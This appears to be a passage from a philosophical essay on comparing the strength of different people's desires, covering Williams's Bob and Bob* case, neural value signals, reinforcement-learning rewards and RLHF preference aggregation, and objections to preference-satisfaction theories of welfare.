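The proportion of desire satisfied gives a worse answer about depression. Suppose Mark has lost interest in almost everything and wants only to sit on the couch watching videos, which he does all day. He has everything he wants, so by this measure he is doing perfectly. The total amount of desire satisfied correctly ranks him low, but it does so because he lacks desires that he doesn't miss. That conflicts with a common reason for holding desire theories, the belief that nothing can be good or bad for someone who doesn't care about it.

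In *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being* (2021), Barrett replies that the total avoids these objections. He suggests that it may also cope with adaptive desires, which people have adjusted to what they can get.

The total does better if frustrated desires count against it, as Heathwood's formulation implies. Suppose the rich man acquires ten more wants and can satisfy only one of them. Counting satisfactions alone, he goes up from 50 to 51. Subtracting the nine frustrations takes him down to 42, so he would have been better off without the new wants. Someone who counts totals can also say that Mark's life has few good things in it without claiming that his indifference is itself bad for him. The comparison between the rich man and the calm woman is harder. Perhaps her wish for a quiet life is far stronger than any wish for a sports car. But if all the desires are equally strong, people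 who use the total have to accept that he is five times as well off.

Anyone comparing strength of desire also has to decide which desires count when a person changes. Voorhoeve raises this problem for any measure of preference satisfaction. If we judge a possible change by a woman's present preferences, we ignore how she would see her own interests afterwards, but if we use her later preferences, we may be relying on values that are very alien to her now.

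### Robbins and Quine

All of this assumes that someone could tell how strong another person's desires are. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that introspection can't measure what is going on in another person's mind, and concluded that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons had already suggested that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody would ever notice if the ratio were the same for everything.

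List accepts most of this but denies that it makes comparison impossible. He compares the problem to one about translation from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A foreign speaker assents to "Gavagai!" whenever an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit!" The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal rabbit stage" would fit everything the speaker does equally well, given suitable changes to the translation of other sentences. Quine thought that no evidence could decide between these translations, and that there was no further fact to discover. People still translate successfully, because conventions and a preference for simplicity rule out the strange alternatives.

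In List's parallel, two people make the same choices and have the same facial expressions and bodily reactions. This evidence fits the simplest hypothesis, that they get the same utility from things, but it also fits the hypothesis that one of them is a "utility monster" who feels everything a thousand times more. The name comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a creature that gains so much more from resources than anyone else that utilitarians would have to give it everything.

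Either of List's two extra assumptions would decide between competing comparisons of how strongly people desire things. For example, if severe deprivation is equally bad for everyone and having plenty is equally good for everyone, each person's preferences over gambles determine how large their other gains and losses are.

The other assumption is that utility has a fixed link to something observable, such as tone of voice, heartbeat, brain activity or how quickly someone chooses when forced to. An observable sign that rises with a person's utility allows level comparisons, while one that responds to changes in utility allows unit comparisons. Someone could still multiply Ruth's utilities by ten, but would then have to suppose that her face shows only a tenth as much of what she feels as other people's faces do.

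Some people think the link really is the same for everyone. Harsanyi defended this view as good scientific method, and called the idea of a hidden difference between people who behave alike "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". Sceptics answer, in Donald Davidson's words, that "there is no scientific reason to postulate anything at all".

List's analogy answers the argument that comparisons are impossible because the evidence doesn't settle them. But a linguist and a foreign speaker can both communicate well enough with the translation "rabbit", whereas Omar, who is stoical, could lose his football pitch if the council adopts the convention that everyone's face is equally expressive. That convention may be wrong about how much he wants the pitch, if there is a fact about that. Even if there is no such fact, he can ask why he should accept a convention that puts him at a disadvantage.

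### The case of Bob and Bob*

The philosopher J. R. G. Williams looks for facts that would make comparisons of people's strength of desire true, and tests proposals on a pair of people whose choices don't reveal whose desires are stronger.

He starts with Ann, who hates walking and hates running slightly less. Over a week her mood worsens until she hates nearly everything else about as much. Her counterpart Ann* loves walking and loves running even more, and over the same week she comes to love nearly everything else as well. By Friday, both would rather run than watch television, Ann because running is the least bad option and Ann* because it is the best of several she loves.

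Their choices still differ slightly. If asked whether their liking for television had changed, Ann would say she likes it less than she used to, and Ann* would say she likes it more. To remove this difference, Williams introduces Bob, who begins the week with Ann's Friday desires, and Bob*, who begins it with those of Ann*. Neither would report a change. Their lives are otherwise as similar as possible.

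Suppose running has a utility of −4 for Bob and 6 for Bob*, while television has a utility of −5 for Bob and 5 for Bob*. Every utility is 10 higher for Bob*, but adding a constant to all of a person's utilities never changes their choices, so we could just as well give Bob the higher numbers and Bob* the lower ones. The zero-one rule doesn't help either, because it would make the two men's desires equally strong.

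Williams thinks that if there are any facts about how people's desires compare, one is that Bob* has a stronger desire to run than Bob does. Robbins would reject the example because he denies that there are such facts. But it is hard to describe a man who hates everything and a man who loves everything without thinking that they differ in what they want.

Davidson hoped to base comparisons on how we interpret other people, since we make sense of their behaviour by reading some of our own attitudes into them. Gandjour recounts Weintraub's objection that this only forces us to place everyone's utilities within the same range, which gives us no information about intensity. Mauro Rossi answered that interpreters assume people would form the same preferences in the same circumstances. That assumption doesn't help here, because Bob and Bob* are in the same circumstances.

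According to Williams's own theory of interpretation, a person's real beliefs and desires are those that make the best sense of how they act, given their evidence. Making sense of someone includes attributing reasonable desires to them where possible. It is unreasonable to want a saucer of mud for its own sake, or to care as much about the difference between granary and white bread as about the difference between a warm room and being tortured to death. This requirement rules out many rescalings of a person's utilities, because multiplying them by a large number would turn a mild preference about bread into an unreasonably strong one.

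But the theory is wrong about Bob and Bob*. It implies that they have the same desires, because they have the same evidence, make the same choices and have the same reasons to want things.

### Adding pleasure and displeasure

Williams's solution is to include feelings among the facts that an interpretation has to fit. These feelings differ between Bob, who finds almost everything unpleasant, and Bob*, who finds almost everything pleasant. Following Eden Lin, Williams treats pleasure as a feeling that accompanies a sensation or belief without being part of it. This explains how two people can have the same sensation from a hot chilli and only one of them enjoy it. He also draws on Lisa Feldman Barrett's model, in which feelings vary along two dimensions, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to aroused. He assumes that everyone's feelings fall within the same two-dimensional space.

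Williams then needs to connect feelings with desires. Adam Pautz had suggested that enjoying something gives a person a reason to want it. Williams disagrees, because someone may hate hearing honest criticism of their work and still want to hear it, and the sensible response is to let go of the bad feeling, not the desire. He proposes instead that feelings and desires ought to match. If someone takes a certain degree of pleasure in believing that something is so, they ought to want it to be so, for its own sake, to the same degree. When the two don't match, either the feeling or the desire might be at fault. A person who enjoys other people's suffering, for example, should stop enjoying it rather than start wanting it.

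The words "for its own sake" matter when good and bad news arrive together. In one of his examples, a monarch learns that a beloved general has died and that the death has saved the kingdom. On balance the monarch wanted this outcome, but should still feel grief at the death as well as joy at the rescue.

The principle creates a conflict when applied to Bob*. An interpreter can give him moderate, reasonable desires that don't match his feelings, or stronger, less reasonable desires that do. Williams ranks matching above reasonableness, so Bob* gets the stronger desires. Bob's gloomy feelings support weaker desires, so the principle correctly assigns the two men desires of different strengths.

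Ordinary people's feelings match their desires less closely. Williams discusses Sally, who devotes much of her life to campaigning against climate change but gets much angrier when somebody cuts in front of her in a queue. He suggests that arousal explains part of the difference, since a queue-jumper calls for immediate action, and he treats any remaining mismatch as irrational. That may be true, but it makes feelings an unreliable guide to the strength of a particular desire. If the council officer relied on them, she might give too much weight to whichever of Ruth and Omar was more easily upset.

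A more basic difficulty is that Williams derives comparisons of desire from comparisons of feeling, and he assumes that one person's feelings can be compared with another's. He likens this to assuming that everyone's colour experiences belong to one range of possible colours. Robbins and Jevons doubted that feelings could be measured against each other in this way. Williams has a good explanation of what could make Bob*'s desires stronger than Bob's, but it won't persuade anyone who shares their doubt.

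### A utility monster and an agent without feelings

Williams mentions Nozick's monster as a creature that desires each further amount of resources more than the previous one. Someone who believes in standards of reasonable desire can call this pattern unreasonable, but it would still show in the monster's choices. The monster would prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a guaranteed half, and rescaling its desires cannot remove that preference. The standards could still affect how strong its desires are compared with ours, by favouring an interpretation that keeps them in proportion.

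That rules out List's version of the monster, which differs from everyone else only by a hidden multiplier, as long as the multiplier doesn't apply to its feelings. If the monster feels a thousand times more pleasure than we do, Williams's theory seems to treat it like Bob*. Its feelings would count for more than the unreasonableness of its desires, so its desires would be enormous. Williams allows that a great gain in reasonableness might sometimes justify a small mismatch, though matching would still count for much more. A utilitarian would therefore still have to prioritise the desires of a monster that felt this much pleasure.

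Suppose an agent, Vera, would rather have a library than a car park and ranks every gamble consistently, but feels nothing about any of it. She still has a utility function. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, as a disposition to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. He holds that only genuine attraction matters to well-being. If he is right, getting the library does Vera no good, so there is no benefit to her to weigh against anyone else's loss.

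Williams's theory is less clear about Vera. If having no feelings counts as having feelings of zero strength, her desires ought to have zero strength too, which conflicts with her choices. It is more natural to say that she has no feelings that the strength of her desires must match. That strength then depends on her choices and on what it would be reasonable for her to want. Two agents like Vera who made the same choices in the same circumstances would have equally strong desires, because they would lack the feelings that distinguish Bob from Bob*.

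### Whether such a theory is still formal

A theory can use feelings without being substantive. If Ruth takes great pleasure in knowing that the meadow is safe, Williams can use her pleasure to determine how strongly she wants it to be safe. Her desire is still for the meadow's safety, whereas a hedonist would count only her pleasure.

But Williams's reasons for the matching principle are partly substantive. He supports it with Shelly Kagan's view that well-being consists in enjoying good things, and with the claim that people should want what is good. If feelings and desires both match the good, they must also match each other. A desire theorist who wanted to stay neutral about what is good could adopt the principle without that support, but would then need another reason to think Sally's anger in the queue is out of proportion.

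Standards of reasonable desire require much more. We can't call a craving for mud unreasonable without a view about whether mud is worth wanting. As Williams notes, standards that only ranked things from better to worse wouldn't help with comparisons. They have to include how much better one thing is than another, or at least where good ends and bad begins. A council officer with standards that detailed could use them to weigh the meadow against the pitch directly, without finding out how much Ruth or Omar wanted either.

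## Reward in brains and in learning machines

Part of the difficulty with Ruth and Omar was that nobody could observe how strongly they wanted things. Neuroscience and machine learning seem to do better. Some neuroscientists believe they can see how much a person values something in the activity of certain brain regions, and engineers who build learning machines assign a numerical value to each outcome themselves. If value is a single number in both cases, perhaps we could compare two agents' numbers.

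### One scale for many goods

Someone choosing between a sandwich and a cinema ticket has to compare things that have little in common. According to the neural common currency hypothesis, the brain does this by placing every option on a single scale of value and picking the highest. In *The root of all value* (2012), a well-known case for the hypothesis, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher pooled thirteen brain-imaging studies and found that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe, responded to the value of several kinds of reward.

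Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, adds that activity in such regions predicts how people will trade one good for another. There is also a theoretical argument that, without a single scale, the brain would seem to need a separate exchange rate for each pair of goods. 100 goods would require 4,950 rates, and 99 of them would have to change whenever one food stopped being nourishing.

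Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, investigated whether the same scale covers single goods and pairs of goods. They gave 14 people a budget of up to $20 and asked what they would pay for snacks, small consumer goods and pairs of these. Over three days of scanning, each person then made over 900 choices between a sum of money and an item or a pair. People valued pairs at less than the sum of their parts. The average bid was $3.34 for one food item and $5.96 for two, and the fitted formula implies that two $4 items are together worth about $6.70.

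Cross and colleagues also trained a program to predict people's bids from their brain activity. In five regions of the prefrontal cortex, a program trained only on single items could predict bids for pairs, and vice versa, which suggests that the brain uses the same code for both. But activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how a bid compared with other bids of its type better than it tracked the bid in dollars. A $4 bid would therefore produce different activity for a single snack, where it is slightly above average, than for a pair, where it is well below average. The trials came in random order, so the scale must have adjusted almost instantly.

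The hypothesis concerns how one brain weighs different goods. Each brain only has to compare its own options, so two brains could use quite different units, which makes it hard to compare people by scanning them. Cross and colleagues' results suggest that even one brain doesn't keep a fixed unit. If a scanner showed a stronger response in Omar than in Ruth, that might just be because he was comparing the football pitch with worse alternatives.

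### The case against a neural currency

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally calculates values at all. The orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, overlaps with the region that Levy and Glimcher studied. Hayden and Niv accept that its activity correlates with value, but attention, arousal and the vigour of a movement also correlate with value and are hard to separate from it in an experiment.

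Some of the evidence also looks more like a record of comparisons than of values. In an early study of monkeys, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv point out that a comparison of values should come after the values themselves, so the brain can't be using this signal to make the comparison. They propose a stricter test, in which two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce about the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml if neurons encode value on a common scale. They knew of no one who had run this test.

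People can also choose without a common scale. Someone looking for a flat might compare rents first, take the cheaper flat if the difference is large, and otherwise compare the neighbourhoods. Psychologists call such shortcuts heuristics. Hayden and Niv argue that heuristics explain many choices, including inconsistent ones, that are hard to explain with theories of value.

Hayden and Niv propose instead that brains often learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. Suppose an animal's four possible actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. In one standard model of learning, an action becomes more likely if it turns out better than expected and less likely if it turns out worse. The animal might end up always choosing the third action, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. No other choice would yield more juice, but nobody could work out from those tendencies that the fourth action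 is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues seems to show something similar in people. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its original pair. That makes little sense if they had learned each option's value, since the punishing option sometimes brought a punishment and the other sometimes brought a reward.

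Sripada replies that such learning still needs a common currency. The juice has to make an action more or less likely by some amount, and if the animal also cares about safety, then food and safety must affect its tendencies through the same quantity. The animal uses the currency to learn, even if it doesn't consult it when choosing. Sripada concedes that people using heuristics don't choose directly by value, but argues that they learn which heuristic to use from how well each has worked. He acknowledges that the evidence on these questions is still contested.

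Sripada seems right about learning, but a currency that operates only during learning doesn't help the council officer much. She wants to know how much better the meadow is for Ruth than the pitch, and after learning, Ruth's brain may have kept only a tendency to choose the meadow.

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further than Hayden and Niv and deny that even one person has a universal scale of value. Suppose a university has to choose between a candidate with a better research record and one with better teaching scores. Walasek and Brown think the selectors can compare the candidates as researchers or as teachers, but have no overall measure of academic quality for trading off research against teaching. If so, a single chooser faces Arrow's problem, with research and teaching in place of Ada and Ben. Walasek and Brown think this helps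 to explain why people's choices are inconsistent. Sripada answers that choices can be inconsistent even with a single scale, because a person's attention wanders between features while they work out where each option belongs on the scale.

### Schroeder's reward theory of desire

Even if each brain has a common currency, comparing two people requires some account of what makes a desire in one brain stronger than a desire in another. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed one in 2004. According to his reward theory of desire, someone wants a thing for its own sake if representing it, for example by seeing it or learning that it has happened, tends to set off a reward signal. A reward signal is an event that causes a particular kind of learning. In humans, two structures in the brainstem produce this signal by releasing dopamine, a chemical that changes the connections between neurons.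 The more power a desire has to change those connections, the stronger it is. Pleasure and motivation usually accompany desire, but Schroeder considers neither essential to it.

Vlaovic (2006), in *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*, argues that Schroeder's theory provides the missing facts about how the strengths of different people's desires compare. On this view, if getting the pitch would set off a stronger reward signal in Omar than keeping the meadow would in Ruth, his desire is stronger, and a scientist could in principle measure the difference. The thousandfold difference between minds that Jevons thought nobody would notice would be a physical difference between two brains.

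The theory also avoids Williams's assumption that people's feelings are comparable. Vera, who ranks a library above a car park but feels nothing about either, could have strong desires on this account if she learned from rewards in the right way. Heathwood could still deny that satisfying them would benefit her.

But it isn't clear how to read strength of desire from the signal. In the experiments Vlaovic cites, dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted. Suppose Ruth was sure the council would keep the meadow, while Omar thought he had little chance of getting the pitch. Good news would produce a larger signal in Omar than in Ruth, even if they wanted their outcomes equally. A scientist would have to correct for this by estimating how each of them would react if they were equally surprised.

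It is even less clear what counts as the same amount of change in two different brains. One could count the connections that change, or take them as a share of all the connections in that brain. The first measure favours large brains. The second counts rewiring a tenth of a snail's connections as much as rewiring a tenth of a person's, which is close to the result that Hausman found unacceptable in the zero-one rule. Schroeder's theory explains well what could make one of Ruth's desires stronger than another, but choosing between these measures looks like the problem of normalisation in a new form. Vlaovic also notes that neuroscientists know much less about the signal for punishment than about the signal for reward, which makes it harder to weigh Omar's desires against Ruth's aversions.

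### The reward hypothesis

Schroeder thought that non-biological systems could also learn from reward signals. Machines that do something like this already exist. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward is simply a number it receives after an action. The machine's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation. Its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards discounted:

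G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains, the user has to define the rewards so as to encourage the desired behaviour. For example, a hospital that wanted a robot to deliver medicines could give it 10 points for each delivery and deduct a point for each minute spent.

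In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when the hypothesis is true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). They treated a goal as a ranking of possible histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles over them. They proved that rewards depending only on the latest step can represent such a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

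Four of the axioms are the ones von Neumann and Morgenstern used: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth is about time. Suppose a robot's owner prefers one possible future to another. Adding the same step to the start of both may leave the difference in value between them unchanged or shrink it by some factor, but it can't increase or reverse the difference. The factor can depend on the step but not on which futures follow it. This makes it possible to calculate the value of a whole history by adding rewards one step at a time.

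Some ordinary goals violate these axioms. Suppose the hospital wants its robot to make one of two trips by lift and the other by ramp, in either order. Whichever route the robot takes first, the other is better for the second trip, so changing the first route reverses the ranking of the routes for the second. Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that a reward based only on the robot's present situation and action cannot express some tasks, including ones like this. Here the hospital could solve the problem by letting the robot remember its first trip and treating that memory as part of its situation.

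More memory doesn't help with every goal. A taxi company might want its cars to be as fast as possible while keeping their average energy use below a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that goals like this can violate independence. A slower plan may be better than a faster one that exceeds the limit. But if each is mixed with the same chance of a very economical plan, both averages can fall below the limit, and the mixture with the faster plan is then better.

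The completeness axiom is the most important one for a common currency, because it requires an agent comparing any two histories to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy are sometimes incomparable doesn't have a complete ranking. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if the reward hypothesis is true, rewards can encode only goals that exclude incomparable and incommensurable values. So we can't use the hypothesis to show that all of an agent's values fit on one scale, because whether they do is part of what has to be established.

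### Why two machines' rewards don't add up

The rewards in Bowling and colleagues' theorem are unique only up to a positive scale factor, much as Ada's utilities were. If an engineer multiplies all of a machine's rewards by 10, every policy's expected return is multiplied by 10, so the best policy stays the best.

Suppose a delivery robot and a cleaning robot share a charger that only one can use tonight. A charge would let the delivery robot make two more deliveries or the cleaning robot clean eight more rooms. If a delivery earns 10 points and a clean room earns 1, the charge is worth 20 points to the delivery robot and 8 to the cleaning robot. If the delivery robot's engineer had instead set the reward for a delivery at 1 and scaled that robot's other rewards to match, the charge would be worth 2 points to the delivery robot, and charging the cleaning robot would earn more points.

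Engineers can also change rewards in a way that moves the zero. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that it is safe to add a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever a machine moves from situation s to situation s′, where Φ gives every situation a number of the engineer's choosing. This technique, known as shaping, can speed up learning by giving a machine hints about where to go. With γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the bonuses over a whole run add up to

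[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each situation after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first. Every policy starts from the same situation, so all policies gain or lose the same amount.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be 2 in the pharmacy, 4 in the corridor and 0 on the ward, where the run ends. A robot that goes from the pharmacy to the corridor gets a bonus of 1.6, and then a penalty of 4 when it reaches the ward. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 3.6, and the total is −2. A robot that never leaves the pharmacy loses 0.2 at every step, which also comes to −2 after discounting.

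Bowling and colleagues' theorem doesn't allow this second kind of change, because they consider preferences over all finite histories, including ones that stop in the corridor, and shaping can change how those histories rank. But shaping doesn't change which policy is best over a complete run, so an observer who knows only how a machine behaves can't tell whether an engineer has used it.

A return therefore has no natural unit or natural zero. Multiplying rewards changes how much a machine seems to gain, and shaping changes how well off it seems to be. An engineer could apply one of the normalisation rules that economists use, but would need a reason to choose that rule over the others.

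Under Schroeder's theory, the size of the rewards alone doesn't supply a unit for how much a machine wants something, even if it makes sense to say that machines want things. Larger rewards usually change a machine's internal connections more, but the changes also depend on the learning rate, a number that controls how far the machine adjusts after each experience. In the simplest learning algorithms, multiplying the rewards by 10 and dividing the learning rate by 10 leaves every adjustment the same.

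### Reward models fitted to many people

Engineers sometimes put many people's preferences on one scale. Chatbot developers often can't write down a reward for a good answer, so they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better and use the results to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became well known in the early 2020s.

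The usual way to fit the model relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward. If two answers have equal rewards, the probability is one half. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing, but multiplying the rewards does change the predicted probabilities. Unlike the robots' points, these rewards do have a fixed unit.

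The unit measures how much people agree, not how much they gain. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A, which gives each of them 1 unit more well-being than B, and 40 people prefer B, which gives each of them 5 units more than A. If everyone reports their preference correctly, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The formula fits this result when A's reward is higher than B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. But choosing A gives its supporters a total of 60 extra units, while choosing B would give the others 200. The fitted difference in reward would be the same if each of the 40 people gained 1,000 units from B.

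With only two answers, the model in effect gives each person one vote, as the narrow normalisation rules did for Ruth and Omar. With more answers, if all pairs of answers are equally common in the data, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count, the points-for-position rule that Greaves and Lederman considered for ranking lives. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved this in a 2023 paper on distributional preference learning, which studied judges who differ in ways the model can't see.

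Suppose the 60 people rank a third answer, C, last, while the other 40 put it between B and A:

| | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | A, B, C | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 people | B, C, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B now wins. Fitting the formula to all three pairs puts its reward about 0.3 above A's, even though 60 per cent of people still prefer A. That happens to be the better result here, because the people who put C between B and A have more at stake. But their rankings don't show how much they have at stake, and a developer could have reversed the result by leaving C out, so Hausman's objection to counting alternatives applies too. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggested that a model should estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, which would at least reveal where people disagree.

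People's hesitation can provide some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each person's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their gain in place of the difference in reward. Someone who gains 1 unit from A chooses it only about 73 per cent of the time, while someone who gains 5 from B chooses it more than 99 per cent of the time. In the original example, A now gets about 44 per cent of the votes and B wins. But once people are nearly certain of their choice, a larger gain hardly affects their votes. If the 60 people gained 3 units each from A and the 40 gained 20 each from B, A would win with about 57 per cent of the votes, although the total gains would be 180 from A and 800 from B.

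In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang calculated how bad the results can get. They assumed that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose in this hesitant way. The larger a number β is, the more decisive the users are, and when it is large, even small differences in utility make their choices nearly certain. They defined a training method's distortion as the highest average utility that any system could achieve, divided by the average that the method achieves in the worst case.

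For large β, no method in their setting can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. With a β of 10, for instance, users might get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It trains toward a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any rival policy, and is named after Nash's theory of games rather than his bargaining solution. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of at least about β. Developers usually require the trained chatbot to stay close to an earlier version, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs of answers people compare.

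Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's calculation averages utilities across people, which is meaningful only if those utilities are already comparable. Using the same β for everyone links them to something observable, as List suggested, because equal gains in utility then produce equally reliable choices. But if Ruth answers in a hurry and Omar thinks his answers over, a model that assumes they share the same β will estimate her preferences as weaker than his, even if she cares just as much.

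## The objection that satisfying preferences is not what makes anything good

Even if the council officer could measure how strongly Ruth and Omar wanted things, she would still need a reason to think that satisfying the stronger preference does more good. Many philosophers doubt that satisfying a preference does any good in itself. They argue that preference satisfaction isn't what makes things good for people, because if it were, anything would become good for someone as soon as they preferred it, and people sometimes prefer worthless things.

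The first premise only spells out what the theory means. The second depends on examples, which turn out to raise rather different problems.

### Grass, radios and a stranger on a train

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The preference theory implies that a summer of uninterrupted counting is excellent for him, which most people find hard to accept. But the man enjoys counting, so a hedonist would also have to call it a good summer. The example counts against any theory on which a pointless life can go well, not just the preference theory.

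The philosopher Warren Quinn described a case without the pleasure, in which a man turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and silence doesn't bother him. He has only a strong tendency to turn radios on. Quinn thought this tendency gave the man no reason to do it, and it is hard to see how having the radios on would improve his life. Heathwood could reply that the man isn't attracted to anything and so doesn't genuinely want the radios on. But an economist who infers preferences from choices alone can't give this reply, because the man's choices are consistent.

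Parfit gives an example in which the desire is sensible. You meet a stranger on a train, learn that she is ill and hope she recovers. Years later she does, and you never hear about it. Her recovery is worth a great deal, but it doesn't seem to make *your* life any better. Philosophers call this the scope problem, because people's desires extend far beyond their own lives. Hersch's *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* cites a more extreme example from Scanlon, in which someone alive today wants the colour of Uranus to change in the year 20,000. It is implausible that anyone else would have a duty to improve that person's well-being by bringing this about.

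Sen has often raised a more practical worry, that people adapt their preferences to deprivation. Suppose a family takes Nadia out of school at nine to look after the house and later sends her brother to university. At thirty she wants only a better stove, while he wants a second degree. Her wish for a stove is reasonable, but the trouble is that she has stopped wanting to study. A council that looked for unmet preferences would conclude that education had nothing to offer her and might spend its whole education budget on people like her brother. This seems the most serious of these cases for a common currency, because it happens often and the error tends to favour people who already have more.

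Not all adaptation is bad. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess seems to have gained something real. The social theorist Jon Elster suggested looking at how a preference formed, and distrusting those that change without the person noticing. But Nadia might have deliberately talked herself out of wanting school. Explaining why her case is worse than the runner's probably requires saying something about the value of what she missed.

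### Scanlon on desires and reasons

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who asks for a saucer of mud and insists that it isn't for anything. A listener who took the request seriously would try to find out what the person saw in the mud, such as whether it symbolized something or was delightful in some way. Without such an answer, it is hard to understand what the person wants.

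Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people usually want things because of features that they think make those things worth wanting. Ruth wants the meadow because skylarks nest there. If asked what is good about it, she will talk about the birds, not about satisfying one of her preferences. The preference theory seems to reverse this explanation by making the meadow good for her because she wants it. The objection applies even to Ruth's most sensible preferences, so it doesn't depend on examples about strange people.

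Suppose Ruth could take a pill that would make her want a car park as much as she now wants the meadow. If the council looked certain to build the car park, the pill would give her a satisfied preference in place of a frustrated one. She would probably still refuse it, because it wouldn't help the meadow's skylarks.

A desire theorist can accept all this as a description of how Ruth thinks, but still wants to explain why the meadow is good *for Ruth* when it does nothing for a neighbour who can't tell a skylark from a sparrow. Her caring about it must be part of the explanation. Scanlon can agree, because he counts success in one's rational aims as part of well-being. So the two sides disagree about whether caring about something is enough to make it good for someone, or whether it also has to be worth caring about.

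### Informed preferences

Most defenders of the preference theory respond to the odd cases by counting only some preferences. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of the theory. What is good for someone might depend on the preferences they actually have, on those they can form with accurate information and careful judgement, or on those they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. If a woman craves a curry and doesn't know that it contains nuts she is allergic to, satisfying her actual preference would put her in hospital, but her informed preference is for a different curry.

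Fumagalli defends the middle version, which appeals to informed preferences. Perfectly informed preferences have several problems. For example, a person with complete information might be so different from the real one that her wishes would be irrelevant. Informed preferences are less demanding because they can be partly inconsistent and based on incomplete information. How much information is enough may depend on the person and the choice.

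Some critics, including the economist Robert Sugden, object that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each of us. Fumagalli replies that economists can identify informed preferences without that assumption, citing a method by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel as an example. Their method counts one option as better for someone than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice varies with something irrelevant, such as the order of a menu, the method leaves open which option is better, unless one of the choices resulted from a demonstrable misunderstanding of the options.

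Fumagalli gives two replies to the objection that satisfying preferences doesn't make anything good. First, the theory allows many things besides preference satisfaction to be good in themselves. Friendship can be good for Ruth in itself, not just as a means to something else, even if it is good in this way only because of her informed preferences. Second, satisfying informed preferences can plausibly constitute welfare in most cases. The disputed cases are difficult because of their particular details, and rival theories have disputed cases too.

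Fumagalli also argues that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to benefit people more than satisfying ill-informed or inconsistent ones. That seems true, but it doesn't support the claim that satisfying preferences is what makes things good. If informed preferences usually lead people to what is good for them, we have a reason to trust those preferences as a guide to what is good.

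### The dilemma for idealisation

Anyone who wants to improve people's preferences has to say what makes a preference better. One option is to require only factual information and consistency, but the grass counter may meet both requirements. He may know everything there is to know about grass, friendship and his own prospects, and may rank every possible day without contradiction. By Bernheim and Rangel's standard, counting is better for him than anything else, because he never chooses anything else when he has grass to count. The man with the radios could also meet both requirements, and so could Nadia, if she found out exactly what a school could offer her and still preferred the stove.

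The other option is to require that people appreciate what is worth having. The grass counter then fails the test because he doesn't see the value of friendship. But anyone who applies this test must already have a view about the value of friendship, and could use that view to judge the man's life without asking about his preferences. The philosopher Alexander Sarch has pointed out that explaining welfare by what fully informed people prefer isn't illuminating if being fully informed includes knowing the true theory of welfare.

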